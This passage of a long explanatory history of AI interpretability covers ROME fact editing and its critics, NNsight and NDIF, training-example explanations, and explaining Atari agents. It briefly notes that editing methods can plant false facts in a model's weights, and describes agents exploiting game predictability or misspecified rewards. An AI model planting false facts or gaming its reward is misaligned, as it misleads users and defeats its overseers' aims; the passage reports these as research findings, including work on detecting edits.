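Meng and colleagues had found that edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing picked out, and took this to confirm that the model stored facts there. But they had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits to an individual fact also worked best in the layers that tracing picked out for that fact.

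"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several different layers. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor normally edit, yet edits in the usual range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. If tracing found the best place to edit, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

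Hase and colleagues then measured how well they could predict an edit's success. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so much of the variation probably came from failures at that layer. The high scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held up with other measures of success, a second data set, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods, so the high scores can't fully explain why tracing added so little.

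"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested versions of the task that resembled tracing more closely, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most when the edit forced the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, as in the corrupted run. It still explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The paper concludes that anyone editing a model should ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

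One possible reason is that each layer adds to what the earlier ones computed, so an edit in one layer can override information from another. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit.

This objection applies more to the inference from tracing to editing than to ROME itself. Hase and colleagues still say tracing shows that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME works best there on average. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

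### Side effects and repeated edits

Meng and colleagues note that even a successful ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's famous landmark, and changing that answer requires a second edit.

But the edit can affect more than it should. In GPT-J, the share of correct answers about similar subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. An edited model will generate other claims to fit the new fact, and most of them will be false. Fifteen volunteers who read text from edited models found ROME's output more consistent with the new fact than that of limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

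The two-dimensional example shows why repeated edits are riskier. With correlated keys, moving (1, 0) to (0, 1) also changed the output for (0, 1). Suppose a user makes a second edit, with the same C, so that (0, 1) returns (0, 1) again. The matrix becomes [0.25 0; 0.75 1], which corrects the second key but maps (1, 0) to (0.25, 0.75), undoing a quarter of the first edit. A language model has far more room for separate keys, but each new edit still slightly changes the results of earlier ones, and the formula guarantees only the latest edit.

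In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues tested long series of edits made with ROME and its successor, MEMIT. The models gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then suddenly collapsed.

Meng and colleagues had presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, their method for editing larger numbers of facts. It solves for a whole batch at once, with a penalty for disturbing what the layer already stored, and spreads the change over several layers. In the small example, solving for both keys together gives [0 0; 1 1], which is correct for both. But the problem remains if someone later adds more batches.

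### Model editing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers soon extended the method to other kinds of networks. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the 2020 work to image classifiers, and *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) used a mechanism similar to ROME's to teach an image generator new visual concepts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) describes a method that also makes a small, low-rank change, but learns it directly instead of treating the layer as a memory.

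Editing methods can plant false facts as well as correct them, a danger that Meng and colleagues had raised, and by 2025 some researchers were studying how to detect and undo edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses a pattern that ROME leaves in the edited weights because it adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of each other. The pattern can reveal which layer someone changed, and the weights also hold clues to the kind of fact edited.

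ROME was still in use in March 2026, when *CounterMoral* tested whether editing methods could change a model's moral judgements. Its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, with a smaller test of ROME on Llama 2, from 2023. The researchers skipped causal tracing and used the default layer from the EasyEdit software library, in line with what Hase and colleagues had recommended.

Research in this area is active, but these papers mostly study small or old models and don't show that any AI company corrects its products this way. A company can also give the model an up-to-date document when a user asks a question, which doesn't change the weights and is easy to reverse.

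### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Causal tracing, ROME and the earlier experiments with units all need access to the inside of a model while it runs. The largest models don't fit on one computer, so most university researchers can't study them this way. Two people from the BBN team later built tools to address this problem.

David Bau, who was at MIT for the 2020 paper, had moved to Northeastern University by the time of ROME. The university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) names him as lead investigator of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman co-wrote the BBN team's retrospective while at Raytheon BBN. The Org, a website of professional profiles, lists him as a former senior scientist there who became NDIF's principal research software engineer in October 2023. The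 site is a weak source for the dates, but *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tools, confirms that he was at Northeastern by that year.

NNsight is a free extension of PyTorch, a standard library for programming neural networks. With a few lines of code, a researcher can read or change numbers at chosen points in a model. In one example, three lines set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Before running these lines, NNsight converts them into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links showing where each one takes a number from the model and where it puts one back.

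The researcher can run this graph on a local copy of the model or send it to NDIF, which already has large models loaded. NDIF runs the graph on the model and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. Several people can share one copy because no experiment changes the stored weights. For models with 3 billion weights or more, remote execution was faster than loading and running the model locally.

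Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers to measure the need for such a service. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. NDIF makes larger models available, but only those with public weights. It can't give researchers access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude unless their owners adopt the system.

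Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge funding from an NSF award, Open Philanthropy and some smaller sources, but no DARPA grant. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* puts the NSF grant at $9 million. HigherGov, which compiles government spending records, showed $6,191,643 committed by October 2025. As of March 2026, NDIF was offering free remote access, using computers at the University of Illinois.

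The connection to the XAI program is therefore through people, and it is fairly close, because *NNsight and NDIF* gives Network Dissection and ROME as examples of the kinds of experiment the tools should support. But the program didn't pay for NNsight or NDIF, and other groups had already built tools for running such experiments on smaller models.

### Deep tasking

The rest of the BBN team ended the program with a different idea about editing. According to the preprint of their retrospective, many XAI teams were getting better results when users could interact with explanations. Ferguson and colleagues proposed going further by letting users edit an explanation and having the system act on the edit. If a drone's explanation for flying around a hill was that it would avoid being seen, an operator could change the reason to saving fuel, and the drone would plan a new route. They called this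 "deep tasking" because the system would have both its objective and the reason for it.

They had tried only parts of the idea. In a navigation test, an agent proposed five routes through a building from a written instruction, and people chose the one they thought followed it best. This raised the agent's score for following instructions from 60.2% to 69.0%. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 84.6%. Seeing the routes helped people correct the agent, but they could only choose among its plans, not edit the reasons behind them.

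A second test came closer to editing. A system had to recognise a new type of aircraft from one photograph. The system showed crowd workers five features that its classifier used, and they picked one to treat as evidence against the new aircraft. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice, but their mistakes were so harmful that the F1 score changed by only 0.006 on average. In another version, users painted over distinctive parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip, and the system built a detector from them. That work was unfinished when the team wrote its retrospective. Ferguson and colleagues noted that people who knew something about the system did better than crowd workers, which is a problem for a method meant to help end users.

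The term "deep tasking" appears in the team's letter and its preprint, but apparently not in later research. Other researchers may have developed similar ideas independently. Bau and Fiotto-Kaufman kept working on ways to intervene in a network, but their tools are for researchers who can write code, not for an operator who wants to correct an explanation.

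## Can training examples explain a decision?

A network gets its weights from its training data, so one way to explain an output is to show the user the training examples that led to it. If a classifier labels an antelope "deer", the cause may be a few mislabelled training photographs. Two XAI teams worked on such explanations. Carnegie Mellon's team looked for the examples that had most affected what a model learned, while the Rutgers team looked for those that would best teach a person to predict the model's outputs.

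### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example in a large data set would take far too long. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how the loss (the measure of error that training is designed to reduce) on a test input would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight in training.

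The calculation requires the inverse of a table called the Hessian, which records how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. The table has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a million weights it has a trillion entries. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published practical ways to approximate the calculation. Gunning and Aha report that Carnegie Mellon improved on the traditional method so that its reinforcement learning system could identify the training data that most influenced a policy's outcome.

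### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the Hessian by looking only at the network's last layer. This layer receives a list of features f and computes a raw score for each class, s = w · f, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They showed that the score is also a weighted sum over all n training examples:

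s = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ

Here fᵢ, sᵢ and Lᵢ are the features, score and loss of training example i. The constant λ sets the strength of a common penalty that keeps the last layer's weights small.

The proof takes two steps. Training minimises the average loss plus λ times the squared size of w. If training has fully settled, the gradient of this total is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) fᵢ + 2λw = 0

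Solving for w gives w = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ, and multiplying by f gives the formula for the score.

A training example therefore matters if its features resemble the new input's and its αᵢ is large. In an ordinary classifier, αᵢ is positive for examples labelled with the class and negative for the rest, and it is largest for examples that the model still gets badly wrong. Suppose a new photograph of an antelope has the features (2, 1), and there are only three training examples. The contributions to the "antelope" score are:

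| Training photograph | Features | αᵢ | Similarity fᵢ · f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Elephant, with an antelope behind it | (1, 2) | −0.6 | 4 | −2.4 |
| Fish | (0, 1) | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

The score is 3.5 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 0.9. The last-layer weights give the same result, since w is (0.9, −0.9) and 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The elephant photograph lowers the score the most because it resembles the new picture but has a different label.

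Yeh and colleagues found a similar case in a real animal classifier, which got 15 of 181 antelope test photographs wrong and labelled 12 of the 15 "deer". For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that lowered the "antelope" score most. These four had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" but also contained antelopes. The researchers suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per picture. Their diagnosis is plausible, and a heat map could not have provided it, but it explains only why "antelope" scored low, not why "deer" scored highest. Retraining without the four photographs would show whether they caused the errors.

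They also simulated a person correcting a data set of cars and horses in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Checking the examples with the largest αᵢ first found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained model was more accurate.

The greatest advantage of representer points was speed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image. Representer points took 0.1 seconds, after a single preparation step of about 7 seconds. For over 30% of the test images, influence functions also gave every training example a value of exactly zero, so they could not rank the examples.

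The preparation step is necessary because the formula holds only if the last layer was trained with the penalty and has fully converged. For a model that was already trained, the researchers retrained the last layer with the penalty to reproduce the original outputs, and on CIFAR-10 the match was almost perfect. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) identifies the method's main drawback as using only the features that enter the last layer, whereas influence functions use the whole model.

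The formula divides up a score exactly, but a contribution of −2.4 from the elephant photograph does not mean that the score would rise by 2.4 without it. Removing the photograph would also change the features and the other examples' αᵢ. Influence functions roughly estimate the overall effect of removing an example.

The 2018 paper acknowledges DARPA award FA87501720152 and the company Zest Finance, but does not name the XAI program. The program very probably paid for the work. The award number differs only in its last two digits from FA8750-17-2-0146, which funded the Rutgers X-ray study described below, and the paper's subject matches what Gunning and Aha list for Carnegie Mellon.

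### Tracing the outputs of language models

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic later asked which training examples contribute most to a language model's behaviour. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which greatly reduces the computation needed to work with the inverse of the Hessian. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights.

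They found that the influential examples became more abstract as models grew, and that a passage in one language could affect outputs in another. But influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases. For example, a training sentence that names a country and then its capital might help a model complete text in that order but not text that names the capital first. Similarly, ROME's edits changed a fact in only one direction.

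*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results. Across several tasks, influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason was the error introduced by approximating the Hessian calculation for models this large. Another was that the theory requires fine-tuning to have converged, and it may not have. The most basic problem was that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. These results are a reason to distrust any single example the method picks, but they concern how reliably it finds influential examples, so they don't rule out the broad patterns that Grosse and colleagues reported.

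Both studies belong to a separate line of work, because they use influence functions, the older method that representer points were meant to improve on. Representer points would avoid the Hessian, but they also require training to have converged. They would also be awkward for a large language model, because each of the trillions of tokens in its training text would add a term to the sum.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

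Carnegie Mellon's team also proposed a way to score explanations that assign a weight to each part of an input, such as saliency maps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues reasoned in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) that a faithful explanation should predict how the model's output changes when the input changes. The paper acknowledges DARPA support under the same award number as the representer paper.

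Let Φ be the list of weights and I the amount subtracted from each part of the input x. The explanation predicts that the model's output f(x) will fall by I · Φ. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many choices of I:

infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose hiding the head lowers a bird classifier's score by 0.6 and hiding the grass doesn't change it. An explanation that gives the head 0.6 and the grass 0 has an infidelity of 0. One that gives them 0.4 and 0.2 is off by 0.2 each time, so its infidelity is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The deletion score used for RISE would be the same for both explanations, because both rank the head first.

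The result depends on how the researcher chooses I. Suppose a face detector needs to see only one eye, and its score falls by 0.8 if both are hidden. If the researcher hides one eye at a time, the best explanation gives both eyes a weight of zero, as if they didn't matter. If the researcher hides the left eye, the right eye or both equally often, the best weights are about 0.27 each, and the lowest possible infidelity is about 0.07. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods, including plain gradients and Shapley values, each minimise infidelity for a different choice of I. Researchers who disagree about which method is most faithful may therefore be asking about different changes to the input.

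The second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A user would reasonably distrust a map that changed completely after an invisible change to the photograph. But an explanation that is the same for every input has a perfect sensitivity score of zero and is useless, so sensitivity makes sense only alongside infidelity. The researchers found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of many slightly noisy copies of the input, could make explanations both steadier and more faithful. For gradients on handwritten digits, it cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

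They also designed a map to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed. On ImageNet, this map necessarily had the lowest infidelity of the methods tested, 0.04, but it also had the highest sensitivity. Guided Backpropagation had the next lowest infidelity, 0.15, followed by plain gradients at 0.25. Yet Guided Backpropagation's maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical, so having lower infidelity than other methods is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy.

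To check the measure against human judgement, the researchers trained two classifiers on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the classifier had used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had built the winning explanation by removing one half of the image at a time, so it directly tested what people were asked to guess. The experiment shows that a measure suited to the question can lead to a useful explanation, but it is weaker evidence about cases where nobody knows which change to test.

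Infidelity is still used as a measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses it alongside other criteria and restates the 2019 formula, with the choice of input changes as an explicit part of the definition.

### Bayesian teaching

Infidelity measures how well an explanation predicts a model's behavior, without involving a person. The Rutgers team instead asked whether someone who had seen the explanation could predict that behavior. The team used a simulated learner to choose explanations before showing them to people. Patrick Shafto of Rutgers had been publishing on how teachers choose examples since 2008, so the program paid to apply an existing theory to AI systems.

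In Bayesian teaching, the probability of choosing a set of examples D to explain an AI's conclusion Θ is

P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) P_T(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) P_T(D′)

where the sum covers every candidate set D′. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that the learner reaches the AI's conclusion after studying D, and P_T(D) is any prior preference, such as for smaller sets. Suppose an AI has labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". Three sets of examples would lead the learner to "flagpole" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With no prior preference, the teacher chooses them with probabilities 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The target is the AI's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

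*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that the quality of the explanation depends on that of the learner model. This model is a program, and if it doesn't learn as people do, it will choose examples that teach people the wrong thing.

The same formula can produce saliency maps if the teacher chooses which pixels of one photograph to reveal, rather than choosing a set of photographs. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is mathematically equivalent to RISE, the random-masking method.

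### Predicting an image classifier

Yang and colleagues tested the method with 631 participants and the image classifier ResNet-50. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph and two categories, such as barn and flagpole, and predicted which one the classifier would choose. Across 15 conditions, the researchers varied whether the categories had names, whether participants saw saliency maps, and whether they saw helpful examples, random examples or none. The classifier was wrong in two-thirds of the trials, much more often than usual.

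The main comparison was between people who saw no explanations and people who saw helpful examples and maps, with named categories in both groups:

| | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which the researchers call belief projection. The explanations made people more suspicious of the classifier, so they caught more of its errors but also expected errors that did not happen.

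The overall gain therefore depends on the classifier's unusually high error rate. If the classifier had been right 80% of the time and the rates in the table had stayed the same, correct predictions would have fallen from about 75% to 72%. On the same assumption, the explanations stop helping overall once the classifier is right more than about 64% of the time. They could still be useful if missing an error does much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

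The improvement in catching errors came from the saliency maps. Adding examples made no significant difference overall. Among people who did see examples, helpful ones worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier. The researchers suggest that the examples gave people a clearer idea of what each category looked like. If so, participants were partly learning about the categories rather than the classifier, and a good reference guide to the categories might have helped them as much.

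### Collapsed-lung X-rays

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to AlbuNet, a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. In his slides for DARPA, Turek described pneumothorax as a common battlefield injury and presented the work as a collaboration between Rutgers and GE Healthcare. The paper lists only Rutgers authors and does not mention GE Healthcare.

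AlbuNet estimates the probability of a collapsed lung at every pixel, then bases its diagnosis on how many pixels have a high probability. For each X-ray, the team drew 10,000 random sets of four training images, each with one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. The simulated learner fitted AlbuNet's final decision rule to each set alone, and the team picked a set that made the learner almost certain to reach AlbuNet's diagnosis.

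The eight participants were a medical student and seven radiology residents from hospitals in New York and London. In the first part, each participant diagnosed eight X-rays, studied the examples and saliency maps for each, and predicted AlbuNet's diagnosis. AlbuNet misdiagnosed half of the X-rays, so a participant who guessed, or who knew the true diagnosis and assumed that AlbuNet agreed, would make four correct predictions. The participants averaged six.

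No group made predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. The saliency map showed the pixel probabilities AlbuNet uses to calculate its diagnosis, so a participant could probably have predicted many of its answers from the map alone. Turek reported that the radiologists predicted the algorithm's diagnoses more accurately than they diagnosed the condition, but they had diagnosed each X-ray before seeing any of this information.

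In the second part, participants saw AlbuNet's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar images. Each participant judged eight X-rays with examples and maps and eight with maps only. They certified AlbuNet in 46 of the 64 cases in which it was right and 25 of the 64 in which it was wrong. Folke and colleagues took this as a sign of appropriate trust. But the participants mostly certified AlbuNet when they agreed with its diagnosis, as a competent doctor might do without any explanation. Adding the examples made no reliable difference to their decisions, though a study with only eight participants could have missed a modest benefit.

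Folke and colleagues planned to recruit more doctors and to try other conditions, such as melanoma and breast cancer. They also listed a provisional patent application covering the methods. Both experiments come from the Rutgers team and date from the program's last year, so they can't show whether anyone else took up Bayesian teaching.

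## How do you explain a game-playing agent?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, but a game-playing agent makes thousands of decisions in a row. The reason for a move may lie many moves ahead. An agent in a maze game might turn left to avoid an enemy, to collect a prize, or because that move has always worked at that point in the game. Someone watching the screen often can't tell which.

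Oregon State's team developed several ways to examine an agent's internal workings, while the team led by Charles River Analytics changed the game and recorded how the agent reacted. Both teams began with Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, which researchers use as standard tests, and later built their own scenarios in StarCraft II. PARC's team worked on a simulated drone instead.

### Blurring part of the screen

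Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents with two outputs. One output, the actor, gives a score to each possible action. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will earn from then on. To find out how much a spot on the screen matters, the researchers blurred it and measured how far these outputs moved. They preferred blurring to covering the spot with a grey square, which would add edges and colours that the game never shows. The blurred frame is

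I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and fades to zero around it. The importance of the spot for the actor is

S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the score for action a with the original frame and u′ₐ is the score with the blurred one. Suppose the scores for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The importance is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The same calculation with the critic's estimate gives a second map. Testing one spot every five pixels on an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 runs, and repeating this for every frame produces a video.

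The videos changed the researchers' minds about an agent that won over 95% of its Pong games, often with a shot the built-in opponent could not return. They had thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen. But as the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability, since the same precise series of moves would win the point each time.

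The maps also helped to diagnose weak agents. One that played Ms. Pac-Man badly did not respond to the ghosts it was supposed to avoid. The researchers checked the game's rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

To test the method on a case with a known answer, the researchers trained agents to copy an expert and added a few pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the expert's move. Control agents saw random values there instead. Both groups played well and looked alike, but the maps for the agents given the hint marked the extra pixels. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% after the plain videos to 58.1% after the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. A cue that always appears in the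 same place is also easier to recognise than most faults.

The paper acknowledges a DARPA contract without naming the XAI program, but saliency for agents was part of Oregon State's work for the program.

### Testing what people read into the maps

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good agent often opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. If a map marks the tunnel, this shows only that changing those pixels changes the agent's output, not that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

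Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers use saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that based claims about agents on saliency maps, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims went beyond saying where the agent was focusing and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

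Atrey and her colleagues proposed writing each claim in a falsifiable form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain situation, which leads to a certain behaviour. A researcher then changes the object in the game and checks whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. They used ToyBox, which has versions of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Unlike blurring, this keeps the picture of the game coherent.

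They tested three claims of their own, based on maps of agents they had trained. Two were about Amidar, a game in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies.

| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a tunnel and aims at it | Move the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel; also move the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on where it was |
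| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset the score, randomise it, freeze it or count it down | The agent's reward changed, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern |
| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or farther away | Saliency had almost no relation to distance (correlations from −0.063 to 0.039) |

None of the three claims held up. Atrey and colleagues did not test the 46 published claims they had collected, so the result is not a failure rate for them. The Amidar map correctly indicated that the score mattered, since altering the displayed score affected how well the agent played, but it could not show how the agent used the score. In Breakout, the researchers measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still have been aiming at tunnels. They recommended using saliency maps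 to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), the retrospective by Jensen's Charles River team, relies on this result. The DARPA program probably paid for the test, but the 2019 paper's acknowledgement doesn't prove it, because it cites Air Force contract FA8750-17-C-0120, while the retrospective gives FA8750-17-C-0118 for the team's DARPA work.

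### Reducing a network to a list of states

Many agents use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one frame to the next. The memory is a list of unlabeled numbers, so a map of the screen can't show what the agent remembers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus converted such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a limited number of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. For example, a machine for a ball game might have the states "move up" and "move down" and switch between them when the ball passes the paddle.

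The conversion has five steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and its internal description of the screen at every moment.
2. Train two autoencoders to compress and rebuild these records, one for the memories and one for the screen descriptions. Every unit in the compressed version has to take the value −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the agent, so that everything it sees and remembers passes through these short codes. If the agent now plays worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
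4. Run the modified agent, treat each distinct code as a state or an observation, and record which state follows which.
5. Use a standard algorithm to merge states and observations that are interchangeable.

A code of 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁰, but the Pong agent used fewer than 400 of them, and merging cut these to three or four. The researchers first checked the method on small artificial problems for which they knew the right machine, and it recovered that machine in nearly every case. These are the Atari results with 64 units for memory and 400 for the screen:

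| Game | Original agent's score | Machine's score | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 14 | 119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 12 | 29 |

A machine with only one observation treats every screen as the same, so it can't react to anything. The Freeway agent moved up at every step. The Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then looped through a set of actions, which was not obvious from watching it. In Pong, a given observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state, so the agent didn't need its memory.

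The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders lost points because the autoencoders reproduced rare situations badly. In Breakout, for instance, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first wall, and the machine never pressed it.

Two years later, members of the same group reported that they had struggled to learn much from their small machines. The merging algorithm preserves a machine's behaviour without regard to what its states mean, so one state could cover frames that had nothing in common to a human viewer. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) went back to the large machines from step 4. They drew each fixed run of actions as a single arrow, leaving only the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen. At each decision point, they compared frames that led to different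 branches and computed a map of the pixels responsible for the difference.

In Pong, one decision point remained. At the start of each round, the agent chose among three loops of actions. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical, but the ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each.

To test whether such choices mattered, the researchers replaced one decision point at a time with its most common branch and played the game again. If the score didn't drop, they made the change permanent. In all seven Atari games they tried, they could remove every decision without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points and still scored 1,820 with all of them removed.

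So a saliency map could correctly mark the ball in Pong and still mislead viewers into assuming that the agent was tracking the ball to hit it. This is compatible with the earlier finding that playing Pong required observations but no memory. When a game always unfolds the same way, each frame also shows how far the game has gone, so an agent can follow a fixed routine either by looking at the frame or by counting steps.

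These Atari games were deterministic, meaning that the same actions always had the same results. The researchers also tested tasks that vary from one attempt to the next. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, the machine shrank to two understandable decisions based mainly on the pole's speed and angle. But in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, one machine still had 184 decision points and another had 230. Atari games with added randomness produced machines too large to analyse. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge support from two DARPA programs, XAI and CAML.

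### Splitting up the reward

None of these methods shows a user what reward the agent predicts from a move. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues built agents that predict each type of reward separately.

Many agents choose actions by their Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The agent takes the action with the highest value, but knowing that one action is worth 9 and another 6 explains very little. Most games calculate the reward by adding several amounts, such as points for treasure and penalties for damage, and pass only the total to the agent. Juozapaitis and her colleagues passed on the separate amounts and trained one predictor Q_c for each type c, so that

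Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, one subtracts the predictions type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose the differences are +6 for treasure, +2 for fuel, −4 for damage and −1 for time. The first action is better by 3 overall, and a bar chart of the four differences shows why.

Some games have more than ten types of reward, which makes the chart hard to read. The researchers therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that of all the disadvantages. In this example, the disadvantages add up to 5. The treasure alone is worth 6, so it is the whole explanation, and the user can ignore the fuel.

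A second, shorter list gives the disadvantages that make every item in the explanation necessary. It contains the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left of the explanation after its smallest advantage is removed. In the example, removing the treasure leaves nothing, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, damage. If the damage had been −6, the disadvantages would have totalled 7 and the explanation would have needed both treasure and fuel. Removing the fuel would then leave 6, which damage alone would equal but not outweigh, so the second list would contain both damage and time.

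The predictions make sense together only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, HRA, trained each predictor as if the agent would pursue only that predictor's type of reward. Suppose one path leads to treasure worth 15 and another to gold worth 10, and the agent can take only one. HRA adds up the best outcome for each type and predicts 25, but the agent can get at most 15.

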